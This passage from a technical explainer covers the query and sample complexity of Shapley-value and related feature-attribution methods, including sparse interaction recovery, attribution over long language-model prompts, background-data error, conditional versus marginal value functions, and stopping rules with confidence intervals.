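Suppose a user wants each score to within a factor of two. The explainer must then return all zeros if v is zero everywhere, and at least one nonzero score if v is nonzero at a single mask. It can't distinguish these cases until it queries that mask, which could be any of them. To succeed with 95% probability in both cases, it must query at least 90% of the masks. With 20 features, that is about 944,000 queries, and each additional feature doubles the number.

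Looking inside the model does not help in general. If v is given as a logic circuit, an algorithm with small relative error could determine whether some mask makes the circuit output 1. Musco and Witter point out that this is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

A small additive error is easier to achieve by comparison. An explainer that makes no queries and returns 20 zeros has a Euclidean error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, far below any tolerance a user would ask for. The plain mask average from the second section uses 182,000 queries and does no better in this case. In about 96% of runs, it misses the responsive mask and returns zeros. In the other 4%, it usually finds the mask once and returns scores about 25 times too large. All of these runs are well within the tolerance of 0.1.

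Additive guarantees can be met with few queries because a mid-sized mask barely affects any score. Apart from the empty and full masks, only the 40 masks that keep only one feature or drop only one have much weight, and each counts for 1/20 of that feature's score.

The tradeoff is that the guarantee covers averages and provides little information about rare behaviour. Someone could plant a rule in a loan model that approves one exact combination of entries and nothing like it. An explanation with a tiny proven error would show no trace of the rule, and even the exact Shapley values would show practically none.

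### When only a few features matter

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 features affects the output. The explainer can keep half of the features, see whether the output changes, and continue with the half that contains the important one. This takes ten queries, compared with 1,025 to fit a full additive model.

If k of d features matter, there are C(d, k) possible sets of them. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so finding the set takes at least log₂ C(d, k) answers, or roughly k log₂(d/k) when k is much smaller than d. For five features out of 1,000, k log₂(d/k) is about 38. A real-valued output can carry more than one bit, but noise limits how many.

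Results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, show that on the order of k log(d/k) random masks can be enough, even if the important features aren't known in advance. The usual method is the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The theorems assume that v is close to additive and that the important scores stand out from the noise. The method would fail if a hundred features with small scores together decided the prediction.

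### Sparse interactions

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are each negative alone but positive together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this example in *SPEX* to argue that explanations of language models should include interactions. A 1,000-word input has about 166 million possible three-way interactions, which is too many to try them all. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions are large and looks for those.

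Any value function can be written as a sum over groups T of features:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

As in OddSHAP, the sign is plus if S contains an even number of the features in T, and minus otherwise. The 2^d numbers F(T) are the Fourier coefficients. In the loan model, only four of the eight are nonzero: 0.475 for the empty group, −0.225 for income, −0.125 for savings and 0.075 for the pair. A feature's Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all groups T of odd size that contain it, which gives income 0.45 again.

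The Möbius representation is easier to read. In it, v(S) is the sum of one coefficient for each group that lies entirely inside S. For the loan model, the coefficients are 0.2 for the empty group, 0.3 for income, 0.1 for savings and an extra 0.3 when both are present. A rule that needs ten features at once has one nonzero Möbius coefficient (apart from a constant) but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients.

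Computing the Möbius coefficient of a three-way interaction requires adding and subtracting eight outputs, which makes independent noise almost three times as large. The noise grows further for larger groups. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius representation failed in practice for this reason. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, so computing it reduces the noise.

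SPEX finds the large Fourier coefficients in three steps:

1. It draws b random masks and queries all 2^b combinations of them. A Fourier transform of these outputs sorts the coefficients of v into 2^b bins and adds up those that share a bin. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the queries with a fixed set of features switched in every mask. This flips the sign of a coefficient exactly when its group contains an odd number of the switched features. Switching one feature at a time would reveal the whole group after d repetitions. By choosing the switches from an error-correcting code, SPEX needs only about t log₂ d repetitions for groups of up to t features.
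3. It subtracts each coefficient it has identified from the other bins, which may leave a single large coefficient in a bin that used to hold two, and continues until it finds no more.

Kang and colleagues did this for three independent sets of bins, with b = 8 and t = 5, which took about 3,840 log₂ d queries. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the recovered function predicts on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score single features. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

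*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a further pattern, that large interactions tend to come with large coefficients for the smaller groups of features inside them. On 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from each of the largest interactions gave groups of which more than 80% were also among the largest. Boosted decision trees suit this pattern because a tree splits on one feature before it adds a second. ProxySPEX queries the model on uniformly random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs and extracts the Fourier coefficients from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full set.

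Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the lasso using αd log₂ d masks, where d is the number of features and α is between 2 and 8. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of the lasso, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

| Number of queries | 100 features | 1,000 features | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
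| d + 1, additive model | 101 | 1,001 | Theorem |
| k log₂(d/k), additive model, k = 5 | 22 | 38 | Theorem, up to a constant factor |
| SPEX, 3,840 log₂ d | 25,500 | 38,300 | Design rule |
| ProxySPEX, αd log₂ d | 1,300–5,300 | 19,900–79,700 | Heuristic |

The sorting and sign-flipping in SPEX are exact identities, but no theorem guarantees that SPEX recovers a real model's coefficients within its query budget. Kang and colleagues leave the theory to future work and warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. The model that responds to a single mask is the worst case, since all its million Fourier coefficients have the same size. The number of bins also has to grow if the number of large coefficients grows with d.

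Butler and colleagues call their formula a heuristic. Compressed sensing suggests a query budget proportional to the number of large coefficients times the logarithm of the number of candidates. They assume that the number of large coefficients is proportional to d and that the number of candidates grows as a power of d, which makes the budget proportional to d log d. They add that the bounds do not strictly apply.

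Both methods use far more than d queries at these sizes. Sparsity makes it possible to find interactions at all, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries below what an additive explanation needs. The advantage of ProxySPEX over SPEX may also depend on the number of features. With α = 8, ProxySPEX's formula gives more queries than SPEX's when there are more than 480 features.

### Explanations as messages over a noisy channel

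Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, argue that there are some explanations no method can produce within a given query budget. They treat the set of k important features as a message, each query as one use of a noisy channel, and the explainer as a decoder.

The length of the message is its entropy, log₂ C(d, k) bits if every set is equally likely. For two features out of 12, there are 66 possible pairs and the entropy is 6.04 bits. The capacity is the most information that a single output can carry about the scores. For an additive model with normal noise, a query carries at most

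½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance)

bits. Their converse theorem covers budgets and messages that grow together. If the entropy stays above the number of queries times the capacity by a fixed proportion, the probability of naming the wrong set tends to 1, however the explainer chooses its masks.

Simulations tested this on additive models with 12 features, two nonzero scores drawn from a standard normal distribution, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One decoder fitted all 66 pairs of features and picked the best. It went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding near the predicted number of queries. The lasso needed more queries, and ordinary least squares needed the most. The lasso can therefore fail even when the data are sufficient to identify the right features. But exhaustive search is rarely practical, since finding ten features among 100 would mean trying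 17 trillion sets.

The predicted threshold can be too low. In this test, giving each of the 12 features its own pattern of being kept or dropped takes four masks. Two masks allow only four patterns, so several features must share one, and no decoder can tell those features apart. Yet the information count suggests that two queries might be enough, since 6.04 bits are needed and a query that keeps every feature carries at most 3.8. The count can be too low because it includes information about how large the scores are, as well as about which features have them.

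A more serious problem is the noise. Most classifiers return the same output every time for the same masked input. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the part of the output that an additive function can't fit as normal noise, and say that this gives a lower bound on the capacity. But proving that an explanation is impossible requires an upper bound. If the real channel carries more information than the normal model suggests, the explanation may still be possible. As the noise goes to zero, the capacity formula goes to infinity and the converse no longer rules anything out.

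Paired regression recovers the loan model's exact scores from six queries, because the residuals from the model's nonlinearity cancel in complementary pairs. Random noise of the same size would leave errors in the scores.

In one experiment without noise, Karakaya and Ercetin added a fixed quadratic term to an additive model and used fewer queries than features. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and the lasso kept making errors, which they take as a sign that the queries carried too little information. But a decoder that knew the quadratic term could subtract it and solve a noiseless additive problem. The errors are therefore a limitation of the two linear decoders and not evidence about what other methods could do.

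For images, the user chooses d by deciding how many superpixels, or patches, to cut the image into. Karakaya and Ercetin used a photograph of an astronaut and a simulated model that sums the brightness inside a rectangle around the face and adds normal noise. With 300 queries and ridge regression, the recovered map correlated well with the true one when there were far fewer than 150 superpixels, but the correlation fell quickly as the number of superpixels approached 300. They conclude that beyond some resolution the entropy of the explanation exceeds what 300 queries can convey.

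The paper's formula gives a different limit on the number of superpixels. If ten superpixels matter and each query carries one bit, 300 queries could identify them among about five billion. If the face always covers a tenth of the image, the number of important superpixels grows with the resolution, and the limit is about 640 at one bit per query and higher with less noise. Regression should collapse near 300 superpixels at any noise level, because with more superpixels than queries the equations no longer determine the scores. In a second run with the lasso, the correlation dropped where the entropy passed the estimated information, but that model was also additive, with noise added on purpose.

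The converse holds where outputs are random, for example when a language model samples its text or when each query draws a new baseline. For a deterministic model, the experiments support a weaker rule of using fewer superpixels than queries unless the method exploits sparsity.

### Long prompts

Explaining a language model's answer to a long document combines many features with expensive queries. Three recent methods save queries by making different assumptions.

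*ContextCite* (2024) assumes sparsity. It divides the prompt into sources, such as sentences, to identify which of them led to the response. As *AttriBoT* (2024) describes it, the method deletes random sets of sources, computes the probability the model still assigns to its original response, and fits a lasso to the results. The fit uses log-odds because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and a linear function does not, so the scores add up on the log-odds scale. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same technique and says that it can work with fewer masks (sets of deleted sources) than there are sources, since a model often relies on only a few sources.

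*ContextCite* checked the assumption with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each from a news-summary data set and a question-answering data set. It counted a source as relevant to a sentence of the response if deleting that source alone changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. This test can make a prompt look sparser than it is. If two sources state the same fact, deleting only one changes the probability little, so neither counts as relevant.

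Many commercial services return only text, so an explainer can't see how masking parts of the prompt changes the probability of the original response. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once, for its answer. A smaller open model, Qwen-8B, then computes how probable that answer is under each mask. This assumes that the two models depend on the prompt in the same way. Using more masks brings the scores closer to those of Qwen-8B, but the procedure doesn't measure how far they remain from those of the closed model. The regression adjustment described for Shapley values could correct this difference, but only with more queries to the closed model.

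The evaluation doesn't test the assumption either. On 50 multiple-choice questions, Picov and Goru compared the highest-scoring words with five words per question that they had labelled as influential. RoPE-LIME reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.51. gSMILE, an earlier method that queried the closed model (GPT-4o mini) for every mask, reached 0.37. A method that never observes how the closed model reacts to a mask can therefore agree better with people than one that does, so agreement with human labels is poor evidence about what the closed model used.

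Picov and Goru also propose a sampling scheme that uses c log K masks, a number they describe as logarithmic in the number of features. They tuned c and K by experiment, and in several of the best settings c equals the number of features, so the number of masks grows slightly faster than linearly. With 9 to 11 sentences, this scheme reached an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for deleting one sentence at a time.

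*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the cheap model only to select which part of the document to explain. The cheap model scores paragraphs, then smaller units inside the highest-scoring ones, until a short region remains. The explainer then queries the expensive model with different words in that region masked and the rest of the document intact. If the region has 50 words, the regression has 51 unknowns instead of thousands.

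They tested this with GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts, measuring the average change in output after deleting the highest-scoring words. Focus-LIME scored 0.48. Ordinary LIME with 1,000 masks scored 0, as did explanations taken entirely from the cheap model with 10,000 masks. LIME's failure is unsurprising if the contracts are about as long as Liu and colleagues' 6,000-word example, since 1,000 equations can't determine 6,000 scores unless the scores are sparse. Letting GPT-4o choose the region itself gave 0.49, so the cheap model chose about as well on these contracts.

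Restricting the masks to a region changes what is being estimated as well as the number of queries needed. Words outside the region get no score, so more queries to the model being explained can't show that one of them mattered. Repetition can also make words inside the region score too low. If a contract names the governing law in two places and the region contains only one, deleting that clause may not change the model's answer, and the words that answer the question can all score close to zero.

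## What does filling in the missing features add to the error?

The guarantees so far count evaluations of v. Each evaluation is an average over many replacements for the missing values, unless a single reference applicant supplies them all. Estimating that average adds an error that using more masks cannot remove.

Sarpong and Commey set out the three usual value functions. Let f be the model, x the applicant's file, and T the set of features missing from S.

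- A fixed baseline takes the missing values from one reference file b, so v(S) = f(x_S, b_T).
- The marginal version averages over missing values from a random person X, whatever the applicant's other entries are, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_T)].
- The conditional version averages over people who share the applicant's values in S, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose a model ignores savings and returns 0.9 if income is high and 0.2 if it is low. Among past applicants, 40% have high income and high savings, 40% have neither, 10% have only high income and 10% have only high savings. The applicant being explained has both, and the fixed baseline is an applicant with neither.

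| Value function | v(none) | v(income) | v(savings) | v(all) | Income's score | Savings' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.245 | 0.105 |

All six scores are exact. In the conditional version, savings get a positive score because 80% of people with high savings also have a high income, so knowing that a person's savings are high raises the expected output from 0.55 to 0.76. The other two versions always give a score of zero to a feature that the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent.

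### The error from a finite background

The marginal version averages over a whole population, but the explainer uses only a sample of it, called the background. Shapley values are additive, so the Shapley value of an averaged value function is the average of the individual Shapley values. A marginal score is therefore the mean of the fixed-baseline scores over all possible reference applicants, and a background of n random rows gives a sample mean of those scores.

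In the loan model from the first section, income scored 0.45 against a reference applicant with low income and low savings. The exact score is 0.6 if the reference applicant has high savings but low income, and 0 if they have a high income. In the population above, these scores have mean 0.24 and variance 0.0594. With 100 background rows, the standard error is √(0.0594/100), or 0.024, about a tenth of the mean. It falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of background rows, and averaging over every order of entry doesn't change it.

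Hoeffding's inequality applies to rows as it does to orders. Income's scores have a range of 0.6, so 266 rows are enough to keep the background error within 0.05 with 95% probability.

If the bank only wants the average over a fixed list of reference applicants, using the whole list leaves no background error. The error matters when the list is used to represent a larger population.

Some guarantees cover only the fixed list. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, study models whose value function is a product of one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. If v(S) is the product of the factors uⱼ for the features in S, the Shapley value is

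φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t uⱼ) dt

where the product runs over the other features and t is the probability of keeping each one. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so a standard integration rule with d/2 points, rounded up, gives the exact answer. The method needs to know the factors, so black-box access is not enough.

QuadraSHAP took an average of 0.36 seconds per explanation for a survival model with 396,065 features, with every score guaranteed to within 10⁻⁶. Mohammadi and colleagues state that the guarantee excludes rounding error and the statistical error from a finite background. If scores varied between background rows as much as income's scores do in the loan example, reaching a standard error of 10⁻⁶ would take about 59 billion rows.

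### Splitting a budget between masks and rows

Suppose the explainer draws k orders and n rows and combines every order with every row. The variance of a feature's score is then

A/k + B/n + C/(kn)

Here A is the variance between orders after averaging over the population, B is the variance between rows after averaging over orders, and C is the remaining variance, which comes from particular combinations of order and row. For income in the loan example, A = 0.0036, B = 0.0594 and C = 0.0054. The same formula holds for a plain mask average, with masks in place of orders.

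If the budget allows K combinations, then kn = K. The variance is smallest when n/k = B/A, where it equals 2√(AB/K) + C/K. The standard error then falls only in proportion to 1/K^(1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many queries.

Drawing a new row for every order is better because the K combinations are then independent, and the variance is (A + B + C)/K. With K = 1,000, the standard error for income is 0.031 when eight orders are crossed with 125 rows, and 0.008 when each of 1,000 orders gets a new row. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampler already drew a new row for every order.

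This design also simplifies the guarantee. Each combination gives a contribution between 0 and 0.6, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 266 combinations, or about 800 queries, for an error of 0.05 from both sources combined. The vector inequality from the second section also applies, because it only needs independent vectors of limited length. With 20 features and a new row for each query, 182,000 queries keep the combined Euclidean error within 0.1, apart from the error in v(none). The explainer has to estimate v(none) separately, but an error of 0.05 in that estimate is spread over all the scores and adds only 0.011 to the Euclidean error.

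In a regression estimator, using a new background row for every query adds random noise that complementary masks do not cancel. The explainer can instead use one row for a whole small regression, then average the results over many rows. If the model has 20 features and only pairwise interactions, 40 queries give the exact scores for one row, so the only remaining error comes from sampling the background rows.

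*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) examined one model and one data set, and found that SHAP values and feature rankings were more stable with larger backgrounds. It recommends using as many rows as computing resources allow, possibly the whole training set, but does not determine the best size. It estimates that computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, which is true when the explainer runs every mask on every row. If the explainer instead draws a random row for each query, a background of 100,000 rows takes no more computation than one of 100.

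Better mask sampling cannot remove the differences between explanations that come from drawing different backgrounds. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs still produce different explanations with improved estimators, and that a confident prediction does not guarantee a consistent explanation.

### Why queries cannot determine the conditional version

In a second city, the bank uses the same income-only model, but income and savings are independent. Any given query returns the same answer in both cities. The conditional score of savings is 0.105 in the first city and 0 in the second, so even unlimited queries cannot determine it. The explainer has to learn from data how the features depend on each other.

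With two high-or-low features, the bank can count past applicants. With continuous features, probably nobody in the file has exactly the applicant's income and savings, so the bank has to average over similar people, say those within a distance h in each of s features. Their number is proportional to nhˢ, so the variance is of order 1/(nhˢ). For a smooth function, a well-chosen local fit has a bias of order h². The squared bias and the variance balance when h is of order n^(−1/(4+s)), and the mean squared error is then of order n^(−4/(4+s)).

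In *Shapley Curves*, Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022) proved that this rate also holds for conditional Shapley values. A Shapley curve gives a feature's score as a function of the input. Its mean squared error, integrated over all inputs, is of order n^(−4/(4+d)), and no method can improve on that order for all twice-differentiable functions. The set of all d features determines the rate because it is the slowest to learn.

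| Features | Increase in rows needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 times |
| 3 | 11 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 20 | 4,096 times |

For mask sampling, the corresponding increase in queries is four times at any number of features.

In Miftachov and colleagues' simulations of a nonlinear function of three features with a correlation of 0.8, the integrated squared error for the first feature fell from 10.85 with 300 rows to 3.27 with 2,000. This 3.3-fold drop is close to the 3.0-fold drop that the rate predicts.

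These curves describe how the features relate to the true outcome, a relationship the analyst also has to learn. An explainer that can query the model gets v(all) directly, so the largest set whose value it has to estimate has d − 1 features. By the same calculation, the rate improves only to n^(−4/(3+d)), and halving the error with 20 features still takes about 2,900 times as many rows.

Miftachov and colleagues compare two estimators. One fits a separate regression for every set of features, and the other fits a single model and averages its output over the estimated conditional distribution of the missing features. The second takes less computation but has a larger bias, because the amount of smoothing that suits all d features is too much for the smaller sets. Estimating the conditional distribution adds an error of the same order as the rate above. If the analyst instead averages over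 all rows equally, the scores converge to the marginal version.

Faster rates require more structure. If the function is additive, the squared error can fall as n^(−4/5) however many features there are. Neural networks can also learn faster when the function is built from pieces with few inputs each. But both results for Shapley curves assume independent features, in which case the conditional and marginal versions are equal.

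With 20 features, fitting a separate regression for every subset would take over a million fits, so analysts sample the subsets. Williamson and Feng's *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) therefore splits the total error of a related global measure into error from finite data, error from sampling the subsets, and a remainder. Miftachov and colleagues make the same distinction for single predictions and point out that analyzing KernelSHAP's sampling error gives no information about the error from the data.

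### Averages over many people

Users often average scores over a population to rank features. The average can converge much faster than the individual scores, because errors for different people partly cancel.

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) construct confidence intervals for E|φ(X)|^p, where φ(X) is the marginal score of one feature for a random person X. The case p = 1 is the mean absolute SHAP value, the most common summary, and p = 2 is the mean square. They explain the true expected outcome rather than a given model's output, so they must estimate that expected outcome from n rows of features and outcomes.

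The obvious approach is to estimate each person's score and average the squares. If φ̂ is the estimated score, then

φ̂² = φ² + 2φ(φ̂ − φ) + (φ̂ − φ)²

The middle term can shrink as slowly as the error in φ̂, but a correction removes it. Let ψ(X, X′) be the score of person X with person X′ as the fixed baseline. The average of ψ(X, X′) over X′ is φ(X), so adding 2φ̂(X)[ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] to φ̂(X)² changes its average to the average of φ² − (φ̂ − φ)². The remaining error is the squared term, which is negligible next to 1/√n if the typical error in φ̂ falls faster than n^(−1/4).

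Here φ̂ is a nuisance estimate, a quantity needed only as a step towards the result. Computing ψ requires another, the estimated outcome function, so Whitehouse and colleagues add a second correction that multiplies prediction errors on observed outcomes by estimated weights. The full estimator uses four nuisance estimates, all from separate data.

The resulting estimate is asymptotically normal, with a standard error of order 1/√n, under several conditions. The error in φ̂ must fall faster than n^(−1/4). Certain products of errors, such as the error in the outcome function times the error in the weights, must fall faster than 1/√n. Outcomes must be bounded, and masked inputs must resemble real ones closely enough that the ratio of their probability densities has a finite moment of some order above 2.

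The n^(−1/4) condition is hard to meet without extra structure. For twice-differentiable functions of d features, the typical error is n^(−2/(4+d)), which meets the condition only when there are three or fewer features.

The mean absolute value is harder still because |φ| has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| × tanh(β|φ|) and let β grow with n until the difference is negligible. A larger β makes the correction more sensitive to errors in φ̂. If the scores have a bounded density near zero, φ̂ must converge faster than about n^(−3/8).

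A bank that wants the mean squared score of its own model can query the model, so it does not need to estimate the outcome function. For each person X, it can draw two independent baselines, compute the exact score against each, and multiply the two scores. The product's expected value given X is φ(X)², so averaging over n people gives a standard error of order 1/√n with no nuisance estimates.

The normal approximation breaks down when a feature's score is zero for everyone. Similarly, when a variable's true mean is zero, its sample mean is of order 1/√n, so the square of the sample mean is of order 1/n and follows a skewed distribution instead of a normal one. In Whitehouse and colleagues' theorem, the limiting normal distribution has zero variance when the score is zero for everyone. The estimated standard error also shrinks faster than 1/√n, so the theorem does not show how often the usual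 interval contains zero. This case matters to someone checking whether a postcode has any importance. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest putting a lower limit on the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for a conditional measure, based on how much knowing a feature reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output. The analyst must estimate the features' joint distribution, again with an error below n^(−1/4). In simulations with 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time.

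Coverage fell when features were closely related. At a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for the two features contained the true value in only 73% and 68% of simulations, and more data did not help. Gnasso recommends reporting one joint importance for such features. Coverage also fell to 80% for one of two features when the chosen kind of distribution could not represent how they moved together at low values.

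### Inputs that no applicant would submit

Marginal averaging queries the model on feature combinations that may never occur. Suppose half of all applicants have both high income and high savings, and the other half have neither. A model returns 0.9 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. It also returns 1 for high income with low savings and 0 for low income with high savings, although no applicant has either combination.

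For an applicant with both, the marginal scores are 0.425 for income and −0.075 for savings. The negative score comes entirely from the model's outputs for people who do not exist. A convergence guarantee for this score is still valid, and more queries bring the estimate closer to −0.075. If a later version of the model changed only those two outputs, the scores would change but every real decision would stay the same.

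The conditional version avoids such inputs and gives each feature 0.175. However, it would give the same scores to any model that makes the same decisions on real inputs, including one that reads only income and one that reads only savings. An auditor therefore couldn't use it to find out which entry the model reads. The marginal version distinguishes these two models because it gives 0.35 to the entry each one reads and zero to the other.

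Gnasso holds that conditional and marginal importance measure different things and that neither is better in general. In an example where the output is 2x₁ + x₃ and the unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, x₁ and x₂ have conditional importances of 2.72 and 1.28 and marginal importances of 4 and 0. The conditional version suits a user who wants to know which features carry information about the output. Miftachov and colleagues consider this an advantage for prediction, but they think it makes interpretation harder because the score mixes a feature's direct effect with the effects of related features.

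The marginal version can be read causally because it measures what happens to the output when someone sets the model's inputs to chosen values. Whitehouse and colleagues note that the original SHAP paper used the conditional version, but SHAP's developers later recommended the marginal one for this reason. The most widely used software now uses the marginal version.

A fixed baseline works well for comparing two cases, such as an approved applicant and a rejected one. It needs no population data and adds no background error, but it can create masked inputs as unrealistic as those of the marginal version.

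## How can a user tell whether one explanation has converged?

Worst-case bounds make poor stopping rules. For a mask average over 20 features, the vector inequality required 182,000 queries to guarantee an error that about 20,000 would probably achieve. The user also has to fix that number before the first query, so a model that is easy to explain gets as many queries as an erratic one. The bounds for regression estimators adapt to the model, but only through quantities that take 2^d queries to compute. In practice, users estimate the error from the run itself.

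### A confidence interval for income

Suppose the explainer draws 100 random orders for the loan applicant, and income contributes 0.3 in 46 of them and 0.6 in the other 54. The average is 0.462 and the sample standard deviation is 0.150, so the standard error is 0.015. The 95% confidence interval is 0.462 ± 1.96 × 0.015, or 0.43 to 0.49, which contains the true score of 0.45. If the user knew only that the model returns a probability, Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.462 ± 0.27.

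The narrower interval depends on the estimated variance, which can be badly wrong in a short run. In one run out of 16, the first five orders all give the same contribution. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single wrong number, 0.3 or 0.6. Rare effects cause the same problem in longer runs. If a feature matters in only one order in 1,000, about 90% of runs with 100 orders will miss the effect and give a score of exactly zero with an estimated uncertainty of zero.

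An empirical Bernstein inequality is a compromise. It holds at any fixed number of orders k, as Hoeffding's does, but its main term uses the sample variance s². One version bounds the error by

√(2s² ln(4/δ)/k) + 7r ln(4/δ)/(3(k − 1))

where r is the known range of the contributions. With r = 2, this gives ±0.25 after 100 orders, hardly better than Hoeffding. After 10,000 orders it gives about ±0.0065, compared with ±0.027 from Hoeffding and ±0.003 from the normal approximation.

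### Detecting convergence in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP solves one regression for the whole sample, so the user has no separate contributions from which to compute a variance. *Improving KernelSHAP* proposes splitting the sample into batches and solving a small regression for each. The variance of a score from the full run of m masks should be about b/m times its variance across batches of b masks. For example, if a score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across batches of 500 masks, its standard deviation for a run of 10,000 should be about 0.0045.

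This assumes that the variance falls as 1/m. Covert and Lee could not prove this rate for KernelSHAP, but they found that the variance multiplied by the number of samples stayed constant during a run. The error formula from Liu and colleagues later gave the same rate for large m.

Under Covert and Lee's stopping rule, the explainer stops when every score's standard deviation is below a fraction t, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the loan example that gap is 0.45, so the largest standard deviation must fall to 0.0045, which takes 1,111 random orders. The user can forecast this number early because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The 100 orders above give a forecast of 1,058. In Covert and Lee's experiments, the forecasts tended to start too high and became more accurate as the run went on.

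The rule works badly when all features have nearly the same score. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates is then mostly noise and shrinks along with the standard deviation, so the ratio may never reach 0.01.

### Correct totals and agreeing runs

A correct total is no evidence of convergence, as the single random order in the first section showed. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling produce the right total at any number of queries. Chen and colleagues' 2022 survey describes a correction that gives other estimators the right total by dividing any shortfall or excess equally among the features. The correction never increases the Euclidean error, because the true scores have the same total. But if an explainer queried only the empty and full masks of the loan model, started from scores of zero and applied the correction, it would give every feature 0.233, including the postcode.

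Repeating the whole estimation with new random masks is more informative, since it shows how much the scores vary. It can't reveal an error that all the runs share, because comparing runs measures only the variance, and the mean squared error also includes the squared bias. This matters little for KernelSHAP, which has almost no bias in practice. But Chen and colleagues found that SGD-Shapley, which approaches the KernelSHAP solution through many small random steps, had a high bias compared with other estimators, even though it is consistent. Uncorrected scores from fitted trees also remain biased, and runs that reuse the same background rows share the error from those rows.

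A user can check for estimator bias with few extra queries by re-estimating one or two scores with an unbiased method, such as permutation sampling, and seeing whether each new confidence interval contains the original estimate.

### How many samples a ranking takes

Users often care more about which features come first than about exact scores. Suppose two features have scores that differ by g, and the explainer draws n separate contributions for each. The difference between the two averages has variance (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of single contributions. For the gap to exceed z standard errors, the explainer needs

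n = z² (σ₁² + σ₂²) / g²

samples per feature. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use this formula to plan sample sizes. Income and savings differ by 0.2 and both have a standard deviation of 0.15, so five samples each are enough at z = 1.96. A gap of 0.02 would take about 430 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.002 about 43,000. No number of samples can separate two features with equal scores.

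The formula gives the sample size at which the test succeeds about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer of around 10%, which barely raises that chance of success. A 90% chance would take 2.7 times as many samples as the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If income and savings share the same random orders, income's contribution is high exactly when savings' contribution is low. The variance of the difference then doubles, and so does the number of orders needed.

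### Finding the top k features

The notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants need only a short list of features. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for finding the k features with the highest Shapley values. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature on the list has a Shapley value no more than ε below the true k-th highest.

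A user can sample until every feature's confidence interval is narrower than ε. If the user only needs the top k features, this wastes queries on features that are clearly in or out of that group. Kariyappa and colleagues instead stop when the highest upper limit among the other features exceeds the lowest lower limit among the current top k by no more than ε. An explainer that samples features separately can also use each new round to sample just the two features that set those limits. KernelSHAP can't do this because every mask affects all its scores.

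They tested both ideas on neural networks trained on four credit data sets, explaining only rejections, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. SamplingSHAP samples each feature's contributions separately, and the "@k" versions use the new stopping rule. The table shows the average number of queries.

| Data set | Features | All masks | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP@k | SamplingSHAP | SamplingSHAP@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
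| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 2,048 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 32,768 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 |
| HELOC | 23 | 8.4 million | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| German Credit | 61 | 2 × 10^18 | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 |

The savings on German Credit are 8-fold for KernelSHAP and 14-fold for SamplingSHAP. On Give Me Some Credit, however, every method used more queries than an exact calculation would have needed. Kariyappa and colleagues used a single baseline applicant, so 2,048 queries would have given all 11 scores exactly.

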